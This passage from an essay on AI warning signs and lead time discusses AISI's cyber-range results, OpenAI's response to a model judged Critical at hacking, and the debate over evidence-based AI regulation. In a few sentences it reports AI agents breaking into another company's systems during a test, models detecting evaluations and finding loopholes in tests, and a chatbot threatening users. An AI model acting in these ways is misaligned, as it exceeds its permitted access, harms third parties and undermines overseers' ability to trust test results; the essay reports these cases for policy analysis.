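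Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar in computer security. In April 2026, a model broke into AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network for the first time, and AISI then built harder simulations. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that both models had solved the hardest one in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access. Still, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts had spent five months building the test and that the models solved it at the first attempt.

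AI progress since 2019 fits Hanson's picture of many steps better than it fits a single leap from nothing, but the steps have come much faster than he expected. Outsiders see progress only when a company releases or tests a model, so an ability that grew steadily over months of training can look to them as if it arrived in a day.

### How much notice is enough?

Yudkowsky thought that anyone who plans to wait should have a schedule that lists what to do and how long before the arrival to start. Suppose a sign will appear in *s* years and the problem will arrive in *H* years. People need *a* years to recognise the sign and agree to act, and the lead time is *L* years. They will finish after *s* + *a* + *L* years, so they will be in time only if

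*s* + *a* + *L* ≤ *H*, which means *H* − *s* ≥ *a* + *L*

The left side of the second formula is the notice that the sign gives, which has to cover the lead time and any delay before work begins. This is the lead-time rule again, except that people no longer need to know the date. The couple could ignore every forecast about the road, but only if they had good reason to believe that surveyors always come eight years before the bulldozers.

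OpenAI's safety rules, for example, rank models by how dangerous their hacking abilities could be, and the two upper levels are High and Critical. The company released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, so people who took the first High model as a warning had about six months before a possible Critical one.

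A hospital that had decided to replace its old computers when a model reached High would finish six months late, because it would need two months to approve the money and ten months to do the work. To be ready by August 2026, it would have needed a sign in August 2025. Approving the money in advance would have cut the delay to four months.

The hospital may have longer than this, because it is in danger only once attackers can use such a model freely. If OpenAI's safeguards work and no rival offers an unprotected model of the same ability for another year, the hospital has eighteen months' notice and finishes with six months to spare. Even so, after AISI's results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

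Nobody knows in advance how much notice a warning sign will give, so a plan that relies on one may not work. If every length of notice from zero to two years is equally likely, people have a 50% chance of finishing a one-year job in time and a 75% chance of finishing a six-month one. They can improve the odds by choosing an earlier sign, but earlier signs produce more false alarms. The couple would get more notice if they planted their hedge when a councillor first mentions traffic, but the road might never be built.

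In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a more careful way to choose warning signs than using one person's list. They ask experts which milestones matter and have them draw a graph of how the milestones depend on one another. A milestone that leads to many others is a good candidate because it can warn people of several developments at once. However, the graph shows only the order of events, and people also need to know how much time will pass between them.

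### Commitments that depend on a test

Many AI companies already have plans of this kind, in which they promise to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. Several released models with extra safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies acted when they could no longer show that a model was safe, which gives them more notice than waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

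OpenAI published its plan in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the top level, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that one of its models met this definition, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor the rest of the work for dangerous actions.

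On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and now judged its safeguards good enough. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

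OpenAI could complete its response in four weeks because it had already done much of the work. It had written the rules more than two years earlier and had strengthened its safeguards with every release since February. A company that started thinking about safeguards on 6 August would have needed far longer. Waiting for a warning sign works best for the last part of a job, when people have already done the work that shortens the lead time.

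This arrangement has weaknesses. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when its safeguards were sufficient, and it would lose money by delaying a release. In another case, the warning sign was the harm itself. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, and OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer.

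Tests can also miss a warning sign, because models often detect that they are being tested and, as Bengio and colleagues report, find loopholes in the tests.

### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Governments have the same problem with higher stakes, because a law binds everyone and is hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues call it the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

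People in politics, investment and research have argued that evidence should come before AI regulation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computers. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and sixteen other researchers asked for strong evidence of a risk before governments make major policy commitments. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose policies based on speculative estimates.

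Recent AI history gives this side a good example. Some proposed laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A law that used only this threshold to identify dangerous models could therefore miss some.

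Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it leads governments to neglect some risks. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Researchers do not study all risks equally. Some harms are hard to measure, some have never happened before, and companies keep some of the evidence to themselves.
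2. If governments act only on strong existing evidence, they will neglect the risks that researchers have studied least, however serious those are.
3. Governments can require companies to produce more evidence.
4. Therefore a lack of evidence is a reason to pass rules of that kind, not to delay them.

For the first step, they recall that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report explaining why. They also mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded on its tenth launch after nine successful missions had made it easier to neglect engineers' warnings. Tobacco companies spent years calling for more research as a way to delay regulation.

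The tobacco comparison shows that people can misuse demands for evidence, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is misusing the demand. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose these ties. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but its argument could still be right.

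The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' case is their distinction between substantive and process regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what companies can do with AI, for example by banning a product. *Process* rules limit how they do it, for example by making them register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which cost much less and produce the missing evidence.

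This answers much of the case for evidence first, because wrongly requiring a company to register creates some paperwork, while wrongly banning a product may destroy a business. A threshold based on computing power also does less harm when it only determines who fills in a form. But outside assessments take staff and time, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones, and the information that process rules produce could lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that such laws would be based on evidence, as supporters of evidence first want.

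The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a register of models, incident reports and monitoring, although they did not say what regulators should do about them. For distant problems, these rules are the most important, because a government cannot start work when a warning sign appears unless somebody has to report it. Casper and colleagues listed fifteen such measures and checked who had adopted them by February 2025. The European Union had nine fully in place. Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute that studies AI.
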